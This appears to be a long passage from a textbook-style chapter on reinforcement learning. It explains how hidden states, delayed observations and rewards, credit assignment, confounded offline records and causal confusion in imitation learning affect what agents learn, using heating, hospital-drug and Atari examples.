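Suppose the designer of the heating program never considered the window. In the program's model, either the heater works and ten minutes of heating warms the room nine times in ten, or the heater is broken and never warms it. The program starts by assigning a 99% probability to the heater working. Today the window is open, so the heater runs but the temperature stays the same.

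| Readings without warming | Belief that the heater is broken |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 99% |

After forty minutes the program assigns a probability close to 1 to something false. Its arithmetic is correct, and more readings of the same kind only push that probability higher. An open window isn't on its list of states, so it has zero probability, and the belief update can't change that because it multiplies each state's old probability.

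The mistake may still become apparent if the program switches the heater off, because the room then cools by a degree, which neither explanation allows. This shows that the list of explanations is incomplete, but not what to add to it. The λ-discrepancy can likewise show that something is missing without identifying what it is.

An agent doesn't always need the list. If it has a memory and trains in the real room, it can learn that a temperature that fails to rise will keep failing to rise, and act on this without explicitly representing a window. The Generals.io agent similarly learned to locate the enemy general, but only because the general was in the simulator and affected who won. An agent trained in a simulated room without a window would never experience a window's effects, so more practice or a larger memory wouldn't prepare it for a real room that has one.

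A simulator of a game is also much easier to check than a simulator of a real room. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 real Generals.io games in theirs, and it matched the real game in every cell on every turn, including the cells that players couldn't see. They could make this comparison because the game's own engine computes the complete board. The designer of a room simulator could compare it only with the thermometer's record, and couldn't tell from that record why the two disagreed on some days.

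## Delayed observations, actions and rewards

A simulator can copy every rule of an environment and still leave out the time the agent takes to act. In the Atari emulator and in Go, the game stays as it is until the player moves, so a slow decision is never out of date. Liotet's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, mentions that AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, took more than 30 seconds over its first move against the champion Lee Sedol, which only used up some of its allotted time. A robot's surroundings keep changing while its camera captures a picture, its computer chooses an action and its motors carry it out.

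Rewards can also come late, and the agent then has to work out which of its actions earned them. This problem can arise even when the whole state is visible, whereas a late observation hides the present state.

### Acting on old readings

Suppose the window in the heated room is shut, but each thermometer reading reaches the agent twenty minutes, or two time steps, late. The room starts at 18 degrees and the agent follows the policy "heat below 20". After two steps of heating the room is at 20, but the agent's next two readings are 18 and 19, so it heats twice more. The room reaches 22 and stays there, and the agent loses two points every ten minutes.

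The late reading is an aliased observation. After a reading of 18, the room is now at 20 if the agent has heated twice since, and still at 18 if it hasn't heated at all. The agent can tell these cases apart if it remembers its *pending actions*, meaning those whose effects it hasn't observed yet. For a constant delay of d steps, the full description of the situation at time t is

x(t) = (s(t − d), a(t − d), …, a(t − 1))

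Liotet calls the last state the agent has observed, followed by the d pending actions, the *augmented state*, and cites proofs from 1987 and 1992 that it turns the delayed problem back into an ordinary MDP. The augmented state has to include every pending action. If the agent remembered only that its latest action was "on", it couldn't tell whether the room was at 19 or 20 degrees.

Delays in observing and delays in acting add up. If readings arrive two steps late and the heater responds one step late, the agent needs three pending actions. Rewards complicate this slightly, because a reward that arrives on time can reveal part of a state that the agent can't yet observe. In the heated room, a reward of −1 would show that the temperature is now 19 or 21. *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) rules this out by assuming that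 each reward arrives with the state.

The augmented state has the Markov property, but it can't include information that hasn't arrived. Suppose the heater fails to light one time in five. After a reading of 18 and two pending attempts to heat, the room is at 20 with probability 0.64, at 19 with probability 0.32 and at 18 with probability 0.04. The agent has to choose one action for all three cases. Liotet proves that longer delays lower the best return an agent can reach. Deterministic environments are an exception, because the agent can calculate the present state from the last observation and the pending actions.

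The other drawback is the number of cases to learn. With A possible actions, every observed state can come with Aᵈ different lists, but many of these may lead to the same state. In the room with a reliable heater, "on, off" and "off, on" both add one degree. Lee and colleagues merge lists that imply the same belief about the present state. In a deterministic environment, this leaves no more cases than there are states, and the amount of experience required by their guarantee for Q-learning no longer grows with the delay. When outcomes are partly random, two lists rarely imply exactly the same belief, so the method merges lists with similar beliefs and accepts a limited loss. Lee and colleagues report that a neural-network version outperformed strong methods based on the full list in simulated control tasks, especially with long delays.

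Another approach is to predict the present state and pass the prediction to an ordinary policy. This works well if the prediction is nearly certain. Otherwise it has the same weakness as in the Tiger problem, because a single best guess doesn't include the probability that it is wrong.

All of this assumes a constant delay, but the delay on a wireless link to a flying robot, for example, can vary from moment to moment. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) explains that the agent's belief must then also cover the observations that are still on their way, which makes the problem exponentially larger. A simpler option is to turn the random delay into a constant one. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) describes a scheme in which the agent sends a schedule of actions in each message, so that every action takes effect exactly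 h steps after the agent chose it. The agent therefore acts with a delay of h steps even when messages arrive sooner, and the timing is no longer guaranteed if a message takes longer than h steps.

### A robot at the joystick

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays Atari games that do not wait for the agent to act. The robot, built at Keen Technologies, moves an ordinary Atari joystick with three motors. A small computer runs the game at 60 frames a second on a five-inch screen, and a camera films the screen for the agent. The agent also receives its reward through the camera, as a square code beside the picture. The whole system costs less than $1,000.

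Javed and colleagues measured the delay by displaying a code that commanded a particular action and timing how long the joystick took to send the matching signal. The delay averaged about 165 milliseconds, similar to a typical human reaction time and much longer than the frame or two that sticky actions usually add. This doesn't include the time a neural network needs to choose an action.

The agent receives 30 frames a second, so a delay of 165 milliseconds lasts about five frames. It chooses one of 18 joystick actions every second frame, so five frames contain at most three choices. Each picture on the screen can therefore occur with up to 18³, or 5,832, different lists of pending actions, far too many to learn one by one from a few hours of play. If the agent chose a new action on every frame, there would be 18⁵, or about 1.9 million.

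The network therefore receives a summary of its recent actions instead of the exact list. Eight binary digits represent each action: three for vertical movement, three for horizontal movement and two for the fire button. "Up" and "up and right" differ only in the horizontal digits, so the network can apply much of what it learns about one to the other. The agent keeps a running average of each digit, with recent actions counting most. After the network's first layer has processed the picture, the agent adds eight planes to the result, each filled with one of the averages. The network can then combine what it detects at any point on the screen with the recent actions. The same picture of a ball near the paddle can have a different value depending on whether the paddle is about to move up or down.

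*Physical Atari* summarizes past actions in an average, an input that DQN does not have. This average lacks the guarantee of the full augmented state because it blends the pending actions with older ones.

Javed and colleagues trained the agent on Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. They ran each game at least four times with the same settings, for five and a half hours per run. Nobody had to intervene during about 145 hours of play. The agent learned in all six games, with consistent results across runs. Each run contained about 1.2 million game frames, whereas MuZero learned from 20 billion.

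A delay of this length doesn't prevent learning, but the experiments don't show how much it lowers the score, because the agent always had to cope with the camera, the motors and the delay together. Liotet cites earlier work in which a delay alone sharply reduced the performance of agents in an Atari game.

### A second robot of the same design

In the next experiment, the agents learned for six hours. Javed and colleagues then tested each policy on the same game, using both its original robot and a second one built in the same way, with its own joystick. The policies did worse on the second robot in all six games, with the largest drops in games that depend on precise timing. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball.

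The second robot probably moved its joystick slightly earlier, later or further than the first. The test changed the robot and the joystick together, so we can't tell which one made the difference, but a change in timing would explain why performance on Pong fell so much. The robot's exact response is a hidden variable for the policy, and it never varied during training. A list of pending actions wouldn't solve this by itself, because the policy also has to account for when those actions will take effect.

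On two games, Javed and colleagues let the agent keep learning on the second robot, and its performance improved. Continued learning can therefore correct at least part of the mismatch without anyone identifying its cause. The agent has to make mistakes on the new robot to learn this way, which is acceptable in a game of Pong.

### Which action earned the reward?

Liotet points out that people use "delayed reward" for two situations. In the first, such as chess, it is hard to score each move, so the program gets a single reward for the result. In the second, every action has its own reward, which arrives some steps later. If the agent knows the length of that delay, it only has to match each reward to the right action. The delay may slow learning, but it usually doesn't change the final policy.

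Ordinary algorithms can credit a reward to the wrong action. In the room where readings and rewards arrive twenty minutes late, a reward arriving now belongs to the oldest pending action. SARSA, a standard method for learning values, would credit the action the agent has just chosen. A modified version, dSARSA, credits the oldest pending action instead, and Liotet reports that it performs well in experiments. This correction requires reliable timestamps, which hospital records don't always provide.

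If nobody knows which action produced a reward, the agent faces the full credit assignment problem. It can compare actions by their complete returns, but these also include the effects of everything else that happens afterwards.

Suppose two actions have average returns that differ by D. After the agent's choice, T more rewards arrive, and each contains independent noise with variance s². A single return then has a variance of Ts². If the agent tries each action n times and compares the averages, the difference between them has a variance of 2Ts²/n. For D to be twice the standard error of this difference, the agent needs

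n = 8Ts² / D²

trials of each action. The better action will then have the higher average about 98% of the time.

Suppose a slow radiator needs forty minutes to warm up, and switching it on in the morning improves the day's return by one point, while people coming and going add noise with a variance of 1 to every reward. With sixty rewards a day, the agent needs 480 days of each choice to detect this benefit, or more than two and a half years. If the whole benefit falls within the first hour, the agent could count only the first six rewards and would need 48 days of each choice. But it can do this only if it already knows when the radiator's effect appears, which is part of what it has to learn.

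Methods such as Q-learning, which update each step's value using the value of the next step, avoid much of this noise but pass information back slowly. Suppose an episode has ten steps with a single reward of 1 at the end, and each update moves a value one tenth of the way to its target. The first episode changes only the value of the last step, the second also changes the one before it, and so on. After ten episodes, the value of the first step is one ten-billionth. In this simple chain, it reaches about half its correct value after a hundred episodes. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that for delayed rewards more generally, the number of updates needed can grow exponentially with the delay.

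### What discounting does to distant rewards

Discounting reduces the noise from distant rewards, but it also reduces the rewards themselves. The agent in *Physical Atari* uses a discount rate of 0.99 per frame, so a reward ten seconds (300 frames) away counts for only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of its size.

The formula for the number of trials shows both effects. Suppose s² and D are both 1. Without discounting, comparing two actions over 300 frames takes 2,400 trials of each. A discount rate of 0.99 reduces the total noise to that of about 50 undiscounted rewards, so 400 trials are enough if the better action's benefit appears immediately. If the benefit appears only after ten seconds, discounting also shrinks it to 5% of its size, and the agent needs about 167,000 trials.

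A discount rate applies per step, so its effect in real time depends on how often the agent acts. In the heated room, where a step lasts ten minutes, the same 300 steps would take 50 hours.

### Why a longer memory doesn't solve the problem

Ni and colleagues showed in T-maze experiments that a transformer can recall a signal from 1,500 steps earlier. To find out whether such recall also helps with credit assignment, they defined a length for each. The *memory length* of a task is how far back observations still matter for predicting rewards and later observations. The *credit assignment length* is how many future rewards the agent has to add up before the best action looks better than the others.

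In the maze that tests memory alone, the agent sees the signal at its starting point. Failing to move towards the junction on schedule lowers its next reward, so the credit assignment length is 1. In a second version, the signal is one step to the left of the start. The agent must first walk away from the junction, and it is rewarded for this only when it makes the correct turn at the end, so the credit assignment length is the whole episode.

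At 250 steps, only the LSTMs had trouble in the original maze, but this small change made both LSTMs and transformers fail in the second. Transformers did better than LSTMs at around 100 steps, and extra layers helped at that length, but four layers were no better than two.

The transformers could remember for long enough and did reach the junction, so neither memory nor navigation explains the failure. A likely reason is that looking at the signal doesn't help until the agent knows how to use it, and the agent can't learn to use a signal it rarely looks at.

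Ni and colleagues tested fairly small transformers with standard learning algorithms, so other algorithms or much larger networks might do better. Under their definitions, a late observation requires memory but doesn't by itself make credit assignment harder. Late rewards and actions that take effect late can make both remembering and credit assignment harder.

### Why Go is still learnable

In Go, the program gets no reward until the end of a long game, yet AlphaZero learned to play it. One reason is that the result is always a win or a loss, scored as 1 or −1. The variance of the return therefore can't exceed 1, however many moves the game takes, so the noise doesn't build up as it does in the heated room.

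Counting results would still be far too slow. A move that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51% raises the average result by 0.02. The program would need 20,000 games with each move to detect this difference, according to the formula above with a total variance of 1. It would have to do the same at every position, and most positions in the middle of a game never occur again.

AlphaZero can avoid this because the board is visible, so the network can learn to predict the result from the position without information about which earlier moves were good. Every position in a game provides a training example, and the network can apply what it learns to similar positions. Positions near the end of a game are the easiest to evaluate. As those predictions improve, the search can use them to evaluate earlier positions.

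When the whole position is visible, the program can credit a move as soon as it has played it. If the predicted result rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the move was probably good, even if mistakes follow. If part of the position were hidden, a single prediction would have to cover several different states, and the program could credit the wrong move.

### Moving the reward to an earlier step

RUDDER applies the same idea to tasks with late rewards. Its LSTM is trained on finished episodes to predict the total return at every step. The reward for each step is then the change in this prediction. If the prediction rises from 2 points to 7 when the agent picks up a key that will later open a treasure room, the agent receives 5 points immediately instead of waiting for the treasure.

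If the prediction is wrong, a final correction adds the difference. The new rewards therefore add up to the original return in every episode, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same. With perfect predictions, no action would change the expected value of any later reward, so the agent could judge an action by its immediate reward alone. This in effect reduces T in the formula to 1.

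The LSTM could predict the return well without storing any information about the key, because seeing the treasure at the end of the episode is enough to predict a high return. To prevent this, RUDDER gives the network the changes between successive steps, so that a late input doesn't already summarize everything that came before.

In one test, only the agent's first choice mattered, and later random events added to the final reward. RUDDER learned faster than methods that compare complete returns, and its advantage seemed to grow exponentially with the delay. The benefit was less clear across 52 Atari games, where adding RUDDER to PPO produced higher final scores in 29 and lower ones in 23. The gains were larger in four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards, including Bowling, where RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball. They warn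 that the method may not help when rewards are prompt, and that prediction errors can create misleading rewards.

Later methods divided the return in other ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that gives every step an equal share. This is easy to compute, but *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) points out that it can reinforce useless actions that happened to occur in a successful attempt.

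*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) tests an alternative in Crafter, a survival game where players must gather materials before making tools. The researchers combined the rewards for technological achievements into a single reward at the end of the episode. Recurrent PPO couldn't learn from this reward. The new method uses explanations from a model of the environment to divide the reward among earlier steps. It scored about the same as LaRe, a 2025 method, in episodes of 150 steps, and about twice as high in episodes of 1,000 steps. Its results also improved as episodes grew longer, but longer episodes give the player more time to make things, so the improvement doesn't mean that longer delays made credit assignment easier.

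## Confounders in recorded data and in copied behaviour

An agent that chooses its own actions can detect the benefit of a slow radiator despite a lot of noise, because the noise averages out over enough trials. If the agent learns from a log of someone else's choices, like the caretaker's log of the heated room, part of the error may never average out.

### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill. A drug raises survival from 50% to 60% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. For 1,000 patients, the average results are:

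| Patients | Treated | Survivors among treated | Untreated | Survivors among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 450 | 270 (60%) | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Mild | 50 | 45 (90%) | 450 | 360 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 315 (63%) | 500 | 385 (77%) |

The drug raises survival by 10 points in both severity groups. But if nobody recorded severity, only the last row is available, and the drug seems to lower survival by 14 points. The treated patients did worse overall because nine in ten of them were severely ill.

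More records make the wrong estimate look more certain. With 1,000 patients, the estimate is −14 points, plus or minus about 6 (two standard errors). With 100,000, the margin shrinks to about 0.6. A policy that maximises survival according to these records would withhold the drug from everyone. Survival would then fall from 70% under the doctors' decisions to 65%, although treating everyone would raise it to 75%.

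The records and the true effect weight the same survival rates differently. With u standing for severity:

P(survival | drug) = Σᵤ P(u | drug) · P(survival | drug, u) = 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 90% = 63%

P(survival | do(drug)) = Σᵤ P(u) · P(survival | drug, u) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 90% = 75%

*do(drug)* means giving the drug regardless of severity. The first line uses the mix of patients the doctors chose to treat, and the second uses the mix in the whole hospital. Anyone with records of severity could calculate the second line.

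### Why an agent's own actions are different

An agent that gives the drug by coin toss treats severe and mild cases equally often, so the two lines agree. An agent can also avoid confounding without acting at random. Suppose it gives the drug more often when a patient's blood pressure is low, which is more common in severe cases. Its treated patients are then sicker on average, but it has recorded their blood pressure. Among patients with the same reading, its choice doesn't depend on severity, so it can fairly compare those it treated with those it didn't.

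In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) prove this more generally. If a learner takes into account everything that influenced an action, the outcome that usually follows the action is also the one the action would cause. An agent that learns from its own experience can meet this condition because it knows what information its policy used, but a learner with someone else's records may not meet it. In their example, an athlete knows she is injured and her coach doesn't. The injury affects both whether she shoots and whether she scores, so the coach can misjudge the value of shooting.

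A learner can use records of other people's decisions without hidden confounding if both it and they see everything. AlphaGo trained first on games between Go masters, and Schulte and Poupart cite this as a case without hidden confounders because the board is visible to everyone. This is clearly true for how a move changes the board. A move's effect on the final result is less straightforward, since a strong player both chooses good moves and follows them up well.

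An agent can also create its own confounder by discarding information. If it uses yesterday's blood pressure to choose a treatment but learns from a log that contains only today's, the log again omits a cause of its choices.

### Confounded Pong

A *confounded Markov decision process* extends the drug example to a sequence of decisions. At every step, the environment draws a hidden variable u, which can enter three rules:

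action a = f(s, u), reward r = g(s, a, u), next state s′ = h(s, a, u)

The records contain the observed state s, the action, the reward and the next state, but not the hidden variable u. Although u influenced the actions in the training data, it does not influence those of a learned policy, which chooses its actions from s alone.

In this definition, each u is drawn independently of earlier ones. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, point out that an agent acting in such an environment faces an ordinary MDP, because its history gives no information about the current u. The hidden variable is a problem only when learning from recorded data. In a POMDP, by contrast, the hidden state usually carries over from one step to the next.

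*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) shows the effect in a version of Pong. A skilled program, the demonstrator, plays with the whole screen visible. The learner studies records of these games with the opponent and the score masked. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and can't reach it. The learner can't see the opponent, so shots to the centre look better than they are.

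To learn from such records, Li and colleagues compute a lower limit L on the value of each action:

L(s, a) = P(a | s) · [R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · max L(s′, a′)] + (1 − P(a | s)) · [r_min + γ · min max L(s′, a′)]

P(a | s) is how often the demonstrator chose action a in state s. R is the average reward in the records, T is the transition probabilities in the records, and r_min is the lowest possible reward. Each maximum is over the next action a′, and the minimum is over all next states s′.

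The formula splits the occasions when the demonstrator was in state s by whether it chose action a. When it did, the outcome is in the records. When it chose something else, perhaps for a hidden reason, the records can't show what a would have done, so the formula assumes the lowest reward followed by the worst next state. The true value of the best policy can't be lower than the resulting value.

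Correct lower limits can still lead to the wrong choice. In the drug example, half of the patients received the drug and 63% of them survived. If all the other patients would have died with the drug, survival with it would be 31.5%, which is the lower limit. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of 38.5% without the drug. Both limits are correct, since the true survival rates are 75% with the drug and 65% without it, but a policy that picks the option with the higher limit would withhold the drug.

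Causal-DQN, which Li and colleagues tested, trains a neural network to estimate these limits. For each recorded step, the demonstrator's action gets the usual DQN target. Every other action gets the worst-case target, with the worst next state estimated from a random sample. The table compares Causal-DQN with two ordinary DQNs after a million training steps, with results averaged over five runs. One DQN learned from the same records, and the other learned by playing the masked game.

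| Game | Demonstrator, full screen | DQN playing the masked game | DQN learning from records | Causal-DQN learning from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 232 | 44 | 38 | 283 |
| Asterix | 3,081 | 650 | 429 | 2,587 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131 |
| Chopper Command | 1,280 | 1,192 | 1,076 | 1,658 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 35,400 | 12,416 | 13,674 | 44,196 |
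| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,317 | 1,192 | 882 | 1,748 |
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Q\*bert | 4,421 | 323 | 209 | 4,459 |
| Road Runner | 16,561 | 1,154 | 1,168 | 27,414 |
| Seaquest | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 980 |

Causal-DQN had the highest score of the three learners in every game, and it beat the demonstrator in seven. In Pong, it learned to place the ball in the corners, where the built-in opponent can't return it. In Gopher, where the mask hides the tunnels, its farmer waited near the centre until the gopher broke through the ground, which worked better than the demonstrator's strategy of following the gopher while it was underground. Adding a recurrent layer to the DQN that learned from records didn't help on average.

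However, the Pong scores don't isolate the effect of confounding. The DQN that played the masked game chose its own actions from what it saw, so its data had no hidden confounder of this kind, yet it still lost by almost the maximum margin. Li and colleagues report that DQNs playing these masked games usually start to improve only after about three million steps, so a million steps may be too few for an ordinary DQN to learn masked Pong, with or without confounding. The twelve-game comparison would be a better test if it also included an ordinary DQN trained on the demonstrator's records with the full screen visible, which would remove the confounder and change little else.

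Part of Causal-DQN's success may also come from staying close to what a strong player usually does, since its formula gives low values to actions that the demonstrator rarely chose. This would help with any expert's records, confounded or not, because an ordinary DQN can badly overrate actions that the expert never tried. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) treats missing actions and confounding as separate problems, but the Atari scores don't separate their effects. The games also depart from the theory's assumption that hidden variables are drawn afresh at each step, because the opponent's position in Pong carries over from frame to frame.

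### Repairs and their assumptions

No method can recover the true effect from confounded records alone. Suppose doctors at a second hospital toss a coin to decide who gets a different drug, and that drug really lowers survival from 77% to 63%. If nobody records severity, the two hospitals' records look exactly the same, so a method that gets the right answer from one hospital's records will get the wrong answer from the other's.

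*Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proves that two confounded MDPs can produce identical records but give a new policy different values. The difference grows in proportion to the number of steps. Even infinite data can therefore only narrow the policy's value to a range, unless the analyst adds an assumption.

**Capping the confounder's strength.** The worst-case formula allows the hidden variable to have any influence on the recorded actions. A *sensitivity parameter* Γ limits that influence:

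1/Γ ≤ odds of the action given s and u / odds of the action given s ≤ Γ

The odds of an action are its probability divided by the probability of not taking it. When Γ is 1, the hidden variable has no effect on the decision. In the drug example, half of all patients receive the drug, so the overall odds are 1. The odds are 9 for severe patients and 1/9 for mild ones, so the true Γ is 9.

The cap limits how unrepresentative the treated patients can be. A fair estimate would count each treated severe patient as 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56 patients, because the doctors treated too many of them. It would count each treated mild patient as 0.5/0.1, or 5. The analyst doesn't know who was severely ill, but if half of all patients receive the drug, a Γ of 2 means that every weight must lie between 0.75 and 1.5. Giving the survivors the lowest or highest total weight that the cap permits produces the two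 ends of the range. The table combines the extremes for treated and untreated patients:

| Assumed Γ | Possible effect of the drug on survival, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | −14 |
| 1.5 | −27 to −2 |
| 2 | −36 to +7 |
| 9 (the true value) | −52 to +37 |
| No cap | −57 to +43 |

An analyst who chose a cap of 1.5 would conclude that the drug is harmful, and one who chose 2 would still rule out the true effect of +10. With the correct cap, the range includes the true effect but is too wide to show whether the drug helps. Bruns-Smith and Zhou stress that the cap can't be tested from the data. An expert has to choose it, for example by checking how strongly the recorded variables influence treatment and assuming the hidden one influences it no more strongly. That assumption is most convincing when the records contain most of what doctors look at.

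Longer sequences make the problem worse. Kausik and colleagues show that if Γ is 1 + ε for a small ε, the unavoidable error can grow as fast as ε times the number of steps. The methods they analyse guarantee only that the error grows no faster than ε times the square of the number of steps.

These guarantees require a new hidden variable at every step, such as an accident during treatment. A hidden variable can also stay the same for the whole episode, as a patient's unrecorded genetic condition does. Kausik and colleagues call this a *global confounder* and show that it can be easier to handle, because the analyst can sort whole episodes into groups that behave alike. The window in the heated room is a global confounder for each day. If the analyst knows this and has a copy of the caretaker's log that lists the periods in order, they can infer the window's position from the readings, sort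 the days and recover the one-degree effect after all.

**Proxy variables.** Records may leave out severity but include signs of it. Suppose every patient has two blood tests, each of which identifies severity correctly 80% of the time. The tests make independent errors, and neither test affects treatment or survival. Comparing only patients with the same result on one test wouldn't fully remove the confounding, because the drug would still appear to lower survival by 10 percentage points.

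Using both tests gives the correct survival rates with and without the drug, even though severity was never observed. Among treated patients whose first test was abnormal, 78.4% have an abnormal second test and 60.8% survive. Among those whose first test was normal, the figures are 61.5% and 69.2%. Survival therefore rises by half a percentage point for each one-point drop in the rate of abnormal second tests. In the hospital as a whole, half of the second tests are abnormal. Extrapolating from 61.5% to 50% adds 5.8 points to 69.2%, which gives a survival rate of 75% if everyone takes the drug. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 65% if nobody takes it.

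Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, apply this idea to POMDPs, replacing the two tests with the observations before and after a hidden state. Their main result requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states. It also requires that, whichever action the recorded policy took, the previous observation gives enough information about the next one for the matrix of probabilities linking them to have an inverse. With two possible observations, this second condition is met if the probability of the next observation depends on the previous one.

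Using an earlier observation as a proxy for the hidden state fails if that state is drawn independently at every step, because the observation then carries no information about it. The definition of a confounded MDP rules out hidden variables that persist between steps, so the proxy method does not work there. An analyst therefore has to know whether the hidden variable persists before choosing a method.

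Weak proxies are also of little use in practice. If the blood tests were correct only 55% of the time, the 17-point gap between the two treated groups' second test results would shrink to less than half a point, and random error would hide it. Tennenholtz and colleagues reduce a similar problem by separating the observed and hidden parts of the state, so the tables need only be as large as the number of hidden states. Bruns-Smith and Zhou note that the assumptions behind proxy methods are impossible to verify from the records.

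**Randomised trials** remove the confounder by assigning treatment at random. The treated and untreated groups then contain similar shares of severe patients, and the comparison gives 75% against 65%. The method works only if doctors follow the assignment, and the result applies directly only to patients like those in the trial. In medicine, experiments can also be expensive, dangerous or unethical. Trials of longer treatments need far more patients, because ten yes-or-no decisions in a row produce 1,024 possible sequences, and a trial with 1,000 patients would have about one patient for each.

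Confounded records can still help an agent that can experiment. Juliani and colleagues reverse the worst-case formula by assuming the best about actions that the demonstrator didn't take. This gives an upper limit V(s) on the value of each state s, which they use to guide exploration. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of γV(s′) − V(s). An extra reward of this form doesn't change which policy is best, even if V is a poor estimate, though a poor estimate can slow learning.

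One test uses Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The demonstrator sees all 11 measurements of the robot's state, but the learner can't see the angle of the thigh joint. Without the extra reward, the learner scored less than half as much as an agent that saw everything. Across several such tasks, the extra reward worked better than no extra reward and better than versions that ignored confounding. However, the program only approximates the upper limit. For example, it averages over recorded actions instead of taking the best one, so the proof doesn't fully cover the values it learns.

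### Copying the wrong cue

*Imitation learning* copies an expert's actions instead of estimating which actions earn the most reward. In its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, a network learns to predict the expert's action from the observation. This avoids the mistake about the drug, since a network that copied the doctors would treat the same patients as they do. But the network has to respond to the same things as the expert, and the records don't show what the expert responded to.

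de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to drive from pictures of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on and performs well on recordings. On the road it fails to brake, because the light stays off until somebody does. A network that can't see the dashboard has to watch the road and drives better.

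Suppose each stop lasts 50 frames of video. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first frame, before the light has come on, and again just after the driver releases the pedal. It is right in the other 49 frames of braking and in almost all frames without braking. Testing the rule on more recordings would show the same high accuracy, because the human driver always makes the first press that the rule misses.

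de Haan and colleagues call this *causal misidentification*, although *causal confusion* has become the usual name. Nothing important has to be missing from the picture for it to occur, because the pedestrian or the traffic light can be in full view. *Causal confusion* therefore differs from the problem with the drug records. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) fits both into one framework by treating the hazard that made the driver brake as a confounder of the braking and the light.

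To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observations in five control tasks and games. In Pong, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The network with the number predicted the expert's moves more accurately than one without it, but scored fewer points when it played.

A memory can have the same effect because it also contains past actions. de Haan and colleagues reprint results from a realistic driving simulator, where one network received the car's recent path and another didn't. The network with the history predicted the expert better, but it covered only 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the network without it. It also averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely for both networks. Memory can therefore harm a network that learns only to copy, even though it helps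 a reinforcement learning agent recover hidden state.

Their repair trains one network that can work with any subset of the input variables. There are 2ⁿ subsets of n variables, too many to try, so the program plays episodes with some of them and fits a simple model of how much each variable helps or hurts the score. On Hopper and a simple driving task called MountainCar, tens of episodes were enough to identify the correct variables. The method needs the ball and the number in the corner to be separate inputs, so for Atari games another network first compressed each picture into 30 or 50 numbers. On Pong and one other game, the method then matched the score of networks that didn't see the misleading number, but only those that used the same compressed pictures.

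Asking the expert what to do in selected situations worked on the two simpler tasks but not on Atari. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people looked, which can help a network attend to the road rather than the dashboard.

*Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) describes a pilot who tries to fly a quadcopter straight while gusts push it off course. The recorded path swerves, and a network trained to copy the pilot may learn the swerves as if the pilot had intended them. If a gust affects two successive actions but not the state before them, that earlier state can serve as an *instrument*, a source of variation in the recorded position that is unrelated to the gust. Using only this variation removes the false association the gust creates. A steady wind would break this assumption about the earlier state, because it would already have been blowing then.

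### Mistaking one's own guess for the expert's

An expert may also know something that the learner can't observe. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a choice between two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model that learns from records of the expert's choices will correctly predict that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

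When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. But in all its training data, the opened box contained the prize, so the model then assigns probability one to having chosen correctly, when the true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. The model uses its own action as evidence about the world, although only an informed expert's action would be evidence.

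The correct belief update leaves out the model's own choice. With θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what follows:

after an expert's action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

after the model's own action: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Ortega and colleagues also tested a game with five levers, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever on 60% of turns and each of the others on 10%. If the model pulls lever 3 and wins nothing, the odds that lever 3 is the best, compared with any other lever, should fall to a third. But an expert would be six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it were the best, so a model that treats its own pull as the expert's also multiplies the odds by six, and they double overall despite the loss.

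In one run, the deluded model pulled lever 3 in 19 out of 20 rounds and won five times, although lever 1 was the best. Only one of the deluded model's three runs settled on lever 1, while all three runs that used the correct update ended up mostly pulling it. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains why the results differ.

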